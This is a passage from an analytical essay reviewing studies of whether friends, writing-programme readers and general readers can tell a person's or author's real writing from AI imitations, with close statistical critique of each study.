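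Vox's *Could you spot an AI-written book?* (2026) describes the readers in Vauhini Vara's test as her friends and the people who know her writing best. One was Karan Mahajan, a novelist who teaches at Brown University. In Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan on When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, an interview about her New Yorker essay on the test, Vara recalls that another friend expected Mahajan to get far more answers right than she would herself. Mahajan had craft expertise and had known Vara for decades, but he couldn't tell her passages from the model's. Vara herself did not always recognize her own voice in the samples.

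Vara made the test harder by choosing passages she thought would be tricky, including a couple she thought could pass for AI. This is a fair way to find out whether a model can ever fool a close friend, but a poor way to measure how well the friend knows her writing. If a fifth of a novel's pages lack the author's usual style, a reader who would recognise the rest could still fail a test drawn only from that fifth. Vara also observes that when people say a passage sounds like AI, they often mean that it is clichéd or unoriginal. A friend who thinks highly of her work might therefore mistake one of her weaker passages for AI.

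The passages came from a novel that Vara had not yet published, so a judge couldn't remember having read them. But it also meant that the model could draw on the same published work that a friend would know. Vara prides herself on doing something new in each book. She told Literary Hub that she could have accepted an imitation of her first novel, but it hurt that the model could imitate a book it had never seen. Where the new novel departs from her earlier ones, a friend who expects it to resemble them could prefer the imitation. Schwitzgebel suspects that something similar misled the Dennett experts on the robot question.

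Reading more of an author's work teaches a judge what the author never does, but it can also make the judge more forgiving by showing how much the author can change. Mahajan imagines reading a machine-written novel under Vara's name and noticing that her voice is fainter than usual. He might decide that she had toned her style down, as many authors do late in their careers. His interviewer Whitney Terrell, also a novelist, imitated Cormac McCarthy's sentences in his first novel and wrote much more simply in his second. Someone who has read both knows that Terrell can write either way, and so has less reason to reject an imitation of either style than someone who has read only one.

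Even authors can be unsure about their own sentences. The other interviewer, the novelist V. V. Ganeshananthan, told Literary Hub about a teacher who had sent her papers that students wrote on her novel *Brotherless Night*. One paper quoted a sentence that sounded like her, but she didn't remember writing it and had to search the book to establish that it wasn't there. Years earlier, she had caught some of her own students copying from study guides by Ross Douthat, a former colleague, because she knew his writing so well. Those students had mixed Douthat's actual words with their own, and that difference is much easier to hear than the one Vara's friends were listening for.

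## Friends judging imitations of someone they know

Hanania's subscribers and Vara's friends had published work to judge by. Most people publish nothing, so only those who get their messages know how they write. Three groups of researchers have tested whether such readers can recognise a friend or relative in text. The readers mostly did better than guessing, but not by much.

### The same replies, ranked by strangers and friends

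Guo and colleagues collected their volunteer's answers to 60 prompts. Half the prompts were small talk, such as "What news did you see recently?", and half asked for personal opinions, such as whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions when reading news. For each prompt, judges saw the real answer shuffled among five machine-written ones and ranked all six by how likely it seemed that the volunteer had written each one.

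All five imitations came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One was fine-tuned on the volunteer's messages. Two were not fine-tuned but looked up relevant old messages before answering, and the last two combined both methods.

The seven friends ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. The five strangers ranked some imitations first at least as often as the real answer. The share of first places is hard to interpret, because five similar imitations can split the vote. Head-to-head comparisons avoid this, and the p-values that Guo and colleagues give for them imply rough win rates. The strangers preferred one machine's answers to the real ones about two times in three. The friends preferred the real answers to the best imitation's only about 57% of the time, a chance-corrected score of 0.14. (This assumes between 240 and 420 comparisons, and any number in that range gives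 56% to 58%.)

Friends and strangers differed more in which imitations they liked. The machine that beat the real answers among strangers was one of the two without fine-tuning, and friends ranked those two lowest. When asked about big cities and small ones, the volunteer replied "Big cities" and gave a reason. The answer from the machine that strangers favoured leaned towards big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town, which almost anyone might say. A researcher who used only strangers to choose among the five systems could easily have picked one of the two that friends found least convincing.

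Fine-tuning helped mainly with small talk, where tone and brevity matter, while looking up old messages helped mainly with opinions. But opinions sometimes differed between models. In answers about films, the fine-tuned model favored mysteries and science fiction, one that looked up messages favored action and fantasy, and one that combined both methods favored mostly science fiction. A friend who goes to the cinema with the volunteer might know which answer is right, but a stranger with a summary of the volunteer's education and work would not.

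With so few judges, these results are less secure than their p-values imply. The p-value for the friends' preference, 0.006, assumes that every ranking is independent, but up to 60 of the rankings could come from one friend who is good at recognising the real answers. If each friend counted as one vote and nobody could tell the difference, all seven would still favour the real answers one time in 128, and at least six would do so one time in 16. On the same assumptions, all five strangers would favour the machine one time in 32. Guo and colleagues don't report results for individual judges, so we can't tell how consistent either group was. All twelve also judged imitations of the same volunteer, who may be unusually easy or hard to imitate.

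### Three friends in a chat room

Wellyanto and colleagues devised a game in which three friends share a chat room. One is the interrogator and knows which friend is the target. The target chats normally, while the third friend impersonates the target. Their messages are labelled X and Y, and the interrogator has ten minutes to decide which label is the target's. If the interrogator is right, the interrogator and the target get $5 each. Otherwise the impersonator gets $10. Each group played three rounds so that everyone took every role, and ten groups produced 30 rounds.

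The friends had to plan something together, such as getting a frightened baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper or defusing a bomb in a museum. These topics were meant to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", and anyone who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic could lose that round's prize. The game therefore tests whether people recognise how a friend talks, but leaves out much of what friends know about each other.

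Interrogators were right in 17 of the 30 rounds (57%), but on average they put the probability that they were right at 80%, which was far too high. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, as it was among Hanania's readers, since it averaged 86% for those who were right and 72% for those who were wrong.

With 30 rounds, friends would have to be right about three quarters of the time for a study to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than guessing. If their true rate is 57%, the study would need around 440 rounds, and more if rounds within a group tend to have similar results.

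### How close the friends were

Players rated their closeness, meaning the emotional intensity of each friendship, on the five-point scale. Wellyanto and colleagues averaged the three pairs' ratings to get a group score.

In the closest group, which scored 4.5, the interrogator was wrong in all three rounds. In the next two, which both scored 4.0, the interrogator was always right. Interrogators in the other seven groups were right in some rounds and wrong in others. By luck alone, two or three of the ten groups should have an interrogator who is always right or always wrong, so finding three is unremarkable. The chance that these would be the three closest groups is only one in 120, but nobody predicted this pattern, and many others would have looked just as striking. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that a close friend is better both at noticing when something sounds wrong and at imitating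 the target.

If so, the outcome should depend on who knows the target better. The researchers therefore calculated

impersonator's advantage = closeness of impersonator and target − closeness of interrogator and target

Interrogators did somewhat worse when the impersonator had the advantage (correlation −0.27, 95% interval −0.53 to 0.08), but the true correlation could be zero. Reliably detecting a correlation of that size would take about 105 rounds.

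Only 21 of the 30 rounds, from seven groups, contribute to the measured relationship between advantage and success. Because the roles rotate, the three advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a group whose interrogators were all right or all wrong contributes nothing. Everyone also had to know the others in their group well, which probably kept the differences in closeness small.

### Siblings who rarely text

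Emotional intensity may be the wrong thing to measure, because you can love someone without knowing how they write. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) recruited 114 people who knew at least one of twelve individuals. They had them rate separately how close they were to that person, from strangers to close family, and how often the two texted, from never to all the time. The person being imitated checked these ratings.

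Each judge then chatted for three minutes with a single partner, either the person they knew or a model imitating that person, and decided which it was. They learned the answer before starting the next chat. Some models were prompted with a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. The others were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on 500 to about 13,000 of the person's replies. Most versions could also look up facts about the person in a memory built from old messages.

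| Chat partner | Chats | Judged to be the real person | Judges' chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 285 | 71% | |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5% | 0.65 |
| o1, prompted | 90 | 13% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25% | 0.46 |
| Llama, 500 replies | 94 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Llama, 4,000 replies | 111 | 35% | 0.35 |
| Llama, all replies, no memory | 93 | 42% | 0.28 |
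| Llama, all replies, simple memory | 48 | 41% | 0.30 |
| Llama, all replies, layered memory | 108 | 44% | 0.26 |

The last column is the share of real chats that judges accepted minus the share of imitations they accepted. This difference is the chance-corrected score the judges would get if half their partners were real.

Judges took the real person for a machine in 29% of chats (first row), which lowered their scores considerably. If they had always recognised the real person, they would have scored 0.56 against a model that passed 44% of the time. Their actual score against the best model was 0.26.

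Shi and colleagues found that a small model fine-tuned on only 500 replies passed as often as the best prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude picked up abbreviations and emoji but was much too enthusiastic. These models all date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do when prompted.

Only two facts about the judges significantly predicted how well they did: how often they texted the person and how much experience they had with AI. Closeness was not a significant predictor, and even siblings and friends struggled if they rarely texted the person. This fits the Dennett results, where the experts knew him from books but had to judge paragraphs written for an interviewer. The familiarity that matters seems to be with the same kind of writing.

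However, the model the judge was talking to mattered more than anything about the judge. The study had no group of strangers, so it can't show how much texting someone helps compared with not knowing them at all. People who text each other constantly may also share jokes, plans and news, which would help them even if they had never noticed each other's style.

A person's style also depends on who they are writing to. When Wellyanto and colleagues built a machine to imitate their lead author, an early version that drew only on his WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved. Another that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. His mother and his dates would each be right to say that a different version sounded like him. A single closeness score can't capture this, since two people who are equally close to him may know different sides of his writing.

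### Seeming human and seeming to be a particular person

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes the usual form of the test, in which an interrogator chats with a human and a machine at the same time. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of games when its prompt gave it a persona to play. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* notes that models can pass as human for 5 or 15 minutes.

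A machine in that test can invent any personal details it likes, such as a sister in Leeds or a dislike of coriander, and the interrogator has no way to check them. A friend of the person being imitated would know that the sister doesn't exist, so a machine can seem completely human and still fail as an imitation of that person. The strangers in Guo and colleagues' study fell between these two kinds of judge, because they could check answers against the volunteer's profile.

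The second half of Wellyanto and colleagues' study shows the difference in live chat. The finished machine used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. It could search 434,085 messages from the lead author's conversations, and its prompt included his personality test, notes on his style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were 20 men who had known him for 2 to 13 years. They thought they were playing the ordinary game with friends, and nobody told them that one player might be a machine.

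In 20 games between the author and the machine, judges picked the author 13 times. When researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. So at least seven of the 13 who picked the author had not suspected a machine and apparently took it for another person. Guessing would produce about ten right answers in 20, so some of those seven probably guessed correctly by chance.

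In another ten games, the machine played against one of the author's friends, who was also imitating him. Judges chose the machine seven times. The author wasn't in the chat, so there was no right answer, and the games measure only which imitation was more convincing, not how well the judges knew him. With ten games, the 95% interval for the machine's share runs from 40% to 89%.

In the games between the author and the machine, the author had to answer two chats at once, which may have made him seem distracted or unlike himself. The judges had already read the machine's messages in an earlier round, and half of them had spent that round imitating him. It's hard to say whether these conditions helped or hurt the judges overall.

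### Whether the studies disagree

In studies by Guo and colleagues and by Wellyanto and colleagues, friends choosing between the real person and one good imitation were right about 57% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that friends can pick out the real person's replies, while Wellyanto and colleagues could not show that friends did better than guessing. These conclusions differ mainly because Guo and colleagues had hundreds of rankings and Wellyanto and colleagues had 30 rounds.

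The results in *IMPersona* also fit fairly well with those of Wellyanto and colleagues, whose judges picked the author over the machine 65% of the time. Judges in *IMPersona* accepted 71% of real chats and 44% of imitations. Judges are usually more accurate when they can compare the real person and the imitation side by side. Under a standard model of such judgements, the *IMPersona* judges would be right about 68% of the time in such a test.

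The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the tasks were very different. Guo and colleagues' judges could take their time rereading and comparing six answers to the same question, but they couldn't follow up on anything suspicious. People in the live chat could ask questions, but they had to judge while also planning an elephant rescue.

The rule against personal questions probably made Wellyanto and colleagues' game harder, though perhaps less than one might expect. Shi and colleagues used both general topics, such as whether cereal is a soup, and personal ones, such as favourite holidays. On a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), judges gave the real person an average of 4.4 on general topics and 5.1 on personal ones, so talking about personal matters helped friends recognise each other.

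Personal questions help expose an impostor only if the impostor doesn't know the answers. The best model without a memory scored 3.5 on both general and personal topics, and its gap to the real person grew from 0.9 points on general topics to 1.6 on personal ones. The model with the layered memory scored 3.2 on general topics and 4.2 on personal ones, and its gap shrank slightly, from 1.2 to 0.9. These averages have margins of error of about half a point, so the exact gaps are uncertain. An impersonator who is also a friend of the target remembers shared holidays much better than any of these models. Allowing personal questions might therefore help an interrogator much more against a machine than against a mutual friend.

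In *IMPersona*, judges consistently identified the model when they asked about very recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was at that moment, because the model had no access to such information. Such questions are among the best ways to catch a machine, but they don't work on human impersonators. They also require no knowledge of the person, so some of the judges' success can't be credited to friendship. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character.

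For the same reason, similar scores do not mean that the small Qwen model imitates a person as well as a friend does. The friend had to improvise for ten minutes under questioning, while the model had to produce only a sentence or two. To compare them, the same judges would have to face both kinds of impersonator in the same format, with personal questions allowed in half of the rounds.

### What friends say gave it away

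In interviews after the games, Wellyanto and colleagues' players mentioned wording, personality and biographical facts, which the researchers divided into twelve more specific signals. Most groups of friends relied on only four: word choice, small habits such as typos and emoji, signs of being organised, and signs of being sociable. They rarely mentioned age, background or values, which is unsurprising given that the topic was a runaway train. The researchers didn't compare the signals people mentioned with whether their judgments were right, so the signals friends use may not be the ones that help them judge correctly.

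Friends playing against the machine often noticed that it overdid the author's habits. It used too many emoji and opened three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format. One friend recognised the phrase "let's gooooo" and also knew that the author tends to save it for the end of a conversation, so pointed out that the machine had written it far too early. Several others noticed that things they expected from the author were missing. One had called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, whereas the author would have pushed back. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to stay on topic.

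Style also misled people. Five of the seven judges who chose the machine over the author said they had relied on wording and similar habits. The machine had learned those habits from his messages, just as Claude had learned about Bukele from Hanania's articles.

Facts were useful when friends could connect them to something they had shared. One judge recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. Another was puzzled by a machine-generated reference to the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, because he didn't know whether the author had ever been to New York. Friends know only part of each other's lives, so an unfamiliar fact doesn't prove that the writer is an impostor. In *IMPersona*, a judge read messages from a fine-tuned model about having once owned a 4K camera and used it to photograph friends. The judge didn't remember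 the person being imitated having an interest in photography but still gave the chat 6 out of 7 for seeming human.

Knowing someone's attitudes can also make a judge too generous. In another *IMPersona* chat, the researchers' opening question was which class someone had regularly skipped but still passed. The model replied that it had skipped an insane number of classes, then said it hadn't skipped any. The judge still gave it 7 out of 7, because the disdain for the humanities and the wish for someone to skip class with sounded exactly like the person they knew.

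## Writing-programme readers and general readers on fifty authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied training in writing rather than familiarity with one person's writing. They asked 28 readers from master's programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to compare human and machine imitations of fifty well-known authors. The trained readers preferred the human imitations to those of prompted models, but preferred the machine's style once the researchers had fine-tuned a model on each author's books. General readers did not share the preference for human imitations over those of prompted models, and they liked the fine-tuned models' imitations even more than the trained readers did.

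Training in writing clearly changed what these readers preferred. It's much less clear that it made them better judges of an author's style.

### The same human passages against two kinds of machine

For each of the fifty authors, three writers each wrote an imitation of up to 450 words. The researchers paired each of these 150 passages with one from a prompted model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro). For 30 living authors, they also generated one passage per author with a fine-tuned GPT-4o and paired it with each of the three human imitations of that author. Three trained readers and about twenty general readers judged each pair on style and on quality. They saw the author's original passage only when judging style.

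| Models | Readers | Question | Odds ratio | Chose the machine | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Trained | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted | General | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
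| Fine-tuned | General | Style | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned | General | Quality | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The researchers describe odds ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but trained readers chose the human passages only about two and a half times as often as the machine's. After fine-tuning, the general readers' odds ratio for style is twice the trained readers', a difference of six percentage points in how often the two groups chose the machine's passages.

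The reversal appears on a small scale in imitations of a Junot Díaz passage in which a man's fiancée discovers that he has cheated on her with fifty women. All three trained readers who compared a human imitation with Gemini's preferred the human one. They objected to Gemini's metaphors, such as "a torrent that mirrored the storm inside you", and to the way it explained every feeling. All three who compared the same human imitation with the fine-tuned model's preferred the model's, mostly for its slang and gossipy energy.

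The prompted results cover 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned results cover 30 authors and one model. This difference could explain part of the change, but it doesn't seem to explain much of it. Trained readers chose GPT-4o's style 32% of the time when the researchers only prompted it and 74% after fine-tuning. Among the 30 authors with fine-tuned models, the machine's share of votes on style rose for 29, by a median of 34 points. On quality it rose for 24, by a median of 13 points.

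### Only thirty fine-tuned passages

Readers made 4,320 judgements of fine-tuned text, all on the same 30 machine passages. The researchers didn't account for many readers judging the same passage in their analysis. This matters when readers agree, because one unusually good passage then collects many votes.

The trained readers' 58% preference for the fine-tuned machine writing on quality is the least statistically secure result. Its published p-value is 0.01, but a rough correction for agreement among votes on the same pair raises it to about 0.09. It could reach 0.3 if votes on the same machine passage agree just as closely across its three pairs. The 74% preference on style remains clearly significant after the same correction, as does the rise from 27% to 58% on quality. Fine-tuning therefore stopped the trained readers from preferring the human writing on quality, but it may not have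 made them prefer the machine's.

Results also varied a lot by author. With both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned model won 71 of 72 votes on style for Roxane Gay and 13 of 72 for Tony Tulathimutte, the only author for whom it lost. General readers cast 63 of each author's 72 votes, so these totals mostly reflect their views. Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers, offers two explanations for the loss in the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). He says that Tulathimutte has written few books, which left the model little to learn from, and that his internet slang, transgressive humour and sudden changes of tone are hard to reproduce.

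Lack of text is a doubtful explanation, because the study found almost no relationship between the size of an author's collected works and the model's success. Tulathimutte's two books were the smallest collection, though, so he may fall below some minimum that the other authors exceed. A simpler possibility is that the model produced one poor imitation. The study used only one passage per author, so it can't show whether Tulathimutte is hard to imitate or this passage failed. A single horseshoe may similarly have swayed Orekhov's students. Still, all three trained readers who compared the quality of the model's Tulathimutte passage with that of one human imitation preferred the model's, and one praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice".

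Copying the authors' own phrases is unlikely to explain much of the fine-tuned models' success. The researchers replaced any passage that copied from the original, then checked the final versions against the authors' books. Matching phrases made up between 0% and 10% of each passage. Across the 30 authors, the correlation between this overlap and the model's share of votes on style is 0.31, or about 0.20 without Tulathimutte, and either could easily be due to chance. The model for Ben Lerner won 94% of the votes with no matching phrases.

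The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, typos and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned models' passages before anyone judged them. Readers who care about fluency might favour the corrected passages, particularly if the human writers had no editor.

### How much one trained reader is worth

After fine-tuning, agreement among trained readers rose on quality, from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, but fell slightly on style, from 0.58 to 0.54. The researchers write that agreement among these readers increased, and the drop on style is easy to miss because they report style first for the prompted models and quality first for the fine-tuned ones. Among general readers, kappa rose from 0.10 to 0.26 on style and only from 0.08 to 0.12 on quality.

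General readers did have preferences between the prompted passages and the human ones, despite the 51% share and a kappa of only 0.10. With about twenty readers per pair, random clicking would produce a kappa very close to zero. If the readers split evenly overall with a kappa of 0.10, about two thirds or more of them would favour the same passage in roughly a third of the pairs. They must have preferred the machine's passage in some pairs and the human's in others, in numbers that roughly balanced.

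Averaging many readers also makes up for low agreement. If r is the agreement between two single readers, measured by kappa, the reliability of an average of k readers is approximately

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the style of prompted passages, the panel of 19 general readers had a reliability of 0.68, and the panel of three trained readers had 0.81. One trained reader was about as reliable as 12 general readers. For fine-tuned passages, one trained reader was only as reliable as three or four general readers, and the panel of 21 general readers was more reliable than the panel of three trained ones (0.88 against 0.78).

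Trained readers earned $10 for each comparison of style, and general readers earned about $15 an hour. If a comparison took a general reader five minutes, 12 general readers would cost $15 and four would cost $5, so trained readers would be the better value for prompted text and general readers for fine-tuned text. This calculation covers only consistency within each group, and a large panel of general readers can give a very stable answer that trained readers would reject.

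### Preferring a text because it is recognisably different

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports an earlier analysis with the same 28 trained readers but only 131 general readers. The analysis counted the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual votes. When the machine passage came from prompting, trained readers preferred the human passage in 83% of pairs on quality and 72% on style. When it came from a fine-tuned model, trained readers preferred the machine passage in 62% of pairs on quality and 81% on style, and general readers preferred it in 69% and 80%.

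The two groups no longer differed significantly after fine-tuning, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the machine's writing had become indistinguishable even to trained writers. Their figures show that this can't be literally true. If readers couldn't tell the passages apart, each would win about half the time, so a passage that wins 81% of the time must differ in some way that readers notice. Readers may no longer have been able to tell which passage came from a machine, but they weren't asked to.

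Writing-programme readers and general readers still differed after fine-tuning. In the larger study, with 516 general readers, the gap was statistically significant for both style (p = 0.021) and quality (p < 0.0001). The smaller study's sample was too small to detect it.

### Clichés and the detection program

Chakrabarty and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that trained readers disliked recognisable signs of AI, general readers did not mind them, and fine-tuning removed them. To test this, they used the score that the detection program Pangram gave each passage, from 0 for human to 1 for machine. Among trained readers judging prompted text for style, a rise in the score from 0 to 1 divided the odds of choosing a passage by 6.3, but general readers showed no such penalty.

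Comparing high scores with low scores adds very little to the main result. Human passages nearly always scored close to 0 and prompted ones close to 1, so the comparison is almost the same as comparing machine passages with human ones. An odds ratio of 0.16 means dividing the odds by about 6.4, nearly the same as 6.3, and the two analyses match just as closely on quality. Pangram flagged only one of the 30 fine-tuned passages, which is too few to show much about how readers treat detectable fine-tuned text.

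The researchers then used a mediation analysis to examine which features of the text explained the penalty. They predicted the detector's score from measurable features of a passage, then checked how much of the link between the score and readers' choices those features accounted for. One feature was cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to clichés. Claude listed possible clichés, and two of the researchers separately decided which ones counted.

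Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link among trained readers, and three features including clichés together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Clichés are therefore a plausible cue for trained readers, but about three quarters of the link remains unexplained. The abstract's claim that fine-tuning causes the reversal by removing these habits is too strong, because fine-tuning also taught the models each author's vocabulary, rhythms and favourite subjects, any of which could have caused it.

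Claude's results also fit this explanation poorly. On quality, trained readers chose its passages 43% of the time, close to an even split, but those of GPT-4o and Gemini only 19% of the time. Yet Pangram missed only four or five of the 150 prompted passages, so it must have caught at least 45 of Claude's 50. Trained readers therefore judged passages that were about equally detectable very differently, so what Pangram detects cannot alone explain their preferences.

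In the written reasons for their judgements of a prompted GPT-4o imitation of Tulathimutte, two of the three readers singled out a comparison of email subject lines to tarot cards, and two singled out a comparison of the weeks ahead to a limp strand of spaghetti. Two also criticised the ending for repeating what the story had already made clear. Strained similes and unnecessary explanations aren't clichés, so a count of clichés would miss them. In the university's interview, Dhillon similarly mentions over-explained emotions and a smoothness that did not feel earned.

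Trained readers' ratings of style and quality were also more strongly correlated for prompted text (0.64) than for fine-tuned text (0.39). This would make sense if the same faults had lowered both ratings. The difference was smaller for general readers, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.52 for prompted text and 0.45 for fine-tuned text.

Researchers could test this explanation directly by replacing the clichés in half of the prompted passages, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether trained readers liked the edited versions better. Doing the same with the passages' explanations of feelings would show which habit matters more.

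Training in writing also may not be why the trained readers noticed these habits. All of them had taught undergraduate writing classes, and one who often edited high-school essays claimed to be pretty good at spotting the machine-written ones. People who read a lot of chatbot prose for work may learn to dislike its mannerisms with or without a degree in fiction.

### What the question on the screen asked

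On the style question, trained readers chose the human imitation 71% of the time, and general readers chose it 49% of the time. The question had no right answer, so the study can't show whether trained readers were better judges of Díaz's or Han Kang's style.

The researchers considered including the author's real text as a competitor but decided against it, because readers could look it up online or might have read it already, and would then favour it. They did not ask how well each reader knew each author, so their results can't be divided between people who had read Margaret Atwood, for example, and people who had not.

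The design also gave readers little use for such knowledge. They judged which of two responses was closer to the "Original" paragraph in voice and style. They could do this by comparing the three paragraphs, without knowing the author's other books. Li and colleagues' forum study had the same limitation.

The fine-tuned model's imitation of Díaz shows that resembling one paragraph can differ from resembling the author's work in general. It mentions *fukú*, a curse that runs through his novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao* but does not appear in the original passage readers were shown. One trained reader listed the word among the similarities between the imitation and the original. Someone who knows the novel might take it as authentic Díaz, or as a detail mistakenly brought in from another of his books.

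Familiarity could matter more on the quality question, where readers saw no original. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. The complaint is fair if the reader was judging quality, since nothing on the screen mentioned Wallace. But if the reader was judging style, with a passage of Wallace's above the imitation, the long sentences were probably its best feature.

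It would have helped to ask each reader how many of the author's books they had read. Trained readers made 450 judgements of the style of prompted passages. If they had read the author in half of those cases, the researchers would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between familiar and unfamiliar authors. They could then have separated the effect of knowing the source from the effect of training in writing within one group.

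### Writers judging their rivals

The trained readers had written the human passages. They never judged their own, but they judged work by people from similar programmes. One of them told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that the degree pushes students to write "in this very specific and sort of odd way". Another compared the uniformity of AI prose to that of writing from American programmes. Their preference for the human passages may therefore partly reflect a taste they had learned on their courses. General readers, who had not learned it, would have had no reason to share the preference.

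Shared taste can't be the whole explanation, because the same readers preferred a fine-tuned model's text to the same human passages. It could still have widened the gap between trained and general readers on prompted text. Repeating the comparison with imitations by journalists or professional parodists would show how much of the gap depends on who wrote the human passages.

The writers may also have been fairly easy to beat. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that people with this training are not necessarily good mimics. The writers chose which authors to imitate and had as much time as they wanted, but the fine-tuned models learned from about 583 times as much text, on average, as the writers' instructions contained. The models therefore had more source familiarity than the writers. Their win on style is evidence that studying an author's whole output helps an imitator, but it is little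 evidence of whether such study helps a judge.

### Interviews after the reveal

A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Before each interview, they sent the writer 15 pairs of passages in which the machine-generated one had won on quality. In ten, a judge had preferred it to the writer's own passage, and in five, the writer had preferred it to a colleague's.

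Several writers were shaken. One had believed they could recognise AI writing and was "pretty horrified" to learn that they could not. Another, who had been confident about an imitation of Roxane Gay, began to doubt their own command of language. A third thought they might have judged mainly on readability and overlooked something more unusual. If so, their judgements were closer to those of general readers, who often praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow.

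These second thoughts are hard to use as evidence of how the writers had judged, because they came after the writers learned the answers. The selection of pairs would also have made the writers feel worse. Seeing ten pairs in which the human passage lost, and none in which it won, was misleading because trained readers had preferred the human passage in most of the prompted pairs.

One writer said that "you want to always be picking the person", and was more disappointed by their own choices of AI than by other people's. The researchers never told readers which passages came from machines, but a reader who suspected that some did could have tried to find the human passage and voted for it. If many trained readers did this, their preference for human writing over prompted text would partly measure how well they could spot machine text, and fine-tuned text would have won votes because they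 mistook it for human writing.

### The New York Times quiz

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 as independent support. More than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. Vara's friends, whose difficulties the researchers also mention, at least knew the writer they were judging. The newspaper's readers had a different task. According to the quiz's instructions, quoted on the blog *AI or Humans?* (2026), an AI chose a strong piece of existing writing and wrote its own version "using its own voice". The quiz therefore tested whether people like machine prose, not whether a machine can imitate an author's style.

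The closest comparison is with the general readers' 57% for the quality of prompted passages. The two figures agree fairly well, but they don't support the much larger preferences after fine-tuning. FlowingData (2026) points out that the quiz used short, isolated passages, which don't require sustained coherence. Chakrabarty and colleagues' excerpts have the same limitation. The blog's author, who picked the human passage three times out of five, adds that anyone who reads modern American poetry would probably recognise one of the human samples at once. Such a reader could vote for a favourite poem without comparing the writing. With only five pairs, a different choice of passages could easily have put the machine below 50%, however many people took the quiz.

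## What general readers go by in poems and stories

The fifty-author study recorded which imitations general readers chose, but experiments with poems and very short stories reveal more about why. Readers asked to say who wrote a poem tend to credit the poems they like to a person, which misleads them when the machine's poems are easier to like. This is a reason to doubt their judgement of whether a poem resembles Whitman's work, though they may still be the best judges of which poem people will enjoy.

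### ChatGPT's imitations of ten poets

The best-known study is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), which used ChatGPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. According to Davis's *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Porter and Machery took five less famous poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and the first five short poems ChatGPT produced in each poet's style, regardless of quality. Each participant learned the name of one poet, read that poet's five poems and the five imitations, and said which were which.

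Participants were right 46.6% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. That is slightly worse than guessing, and probably not by chance. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data and counted 950 participants who had explained at least one of their answers. If that many people each judged ten poems by guessing, they would usually be right between 49% and 51% of the time. Something must have misled the participants, and asking more people like them wouldn't have made the overall result more accurate.

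Most of these participants had little experience with poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year or less, 56% described themselves as not very familiar with it, and 67% were "not familiar at all" with their assigned poet. Davis reports that more experienced participants did not do measurably better.

This is weak evidence that knowing a poet doesn't help. Few participants read poetry often, and someone can have experience with poetry without being familiar with Plath. The third of participants who had some familiarity with their poet may have known little more than the name. A fair test would need people who had read a whole book by the poet, and this sample probably contained very few.

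### Remembering a poem and knowing a style

A reader can identify a real poem by remembering it, without knowing the poet's style. This was rare because the chosen poems were less famous. Davis, a computer scientist, recognised two of the Eliot poems but no others, not even the Shakespeare sonnets.

Remembering a poem could also lead readers to the wrong answer, because ChatGPT sometimes copied the original. One of its Chaucer imitations is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. One of its Dickinson imitations begins with the whole first stanza of "Hope is the thing with feathers". Readers who recognised that stanza had good reason to answer "Dickinson", but the study counted that answer as wrong.

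Style should have been a much better guide. Davis finds that the imitations have almost nothing in common with the poets' styles, except that the Shakespeare ones are sonnets. All five Whitman imitations are in rhymed four-line stanzas, while Whitman is famous for long, unrhymed lines. Someone who had read only a page or two of Whitman could notice this.

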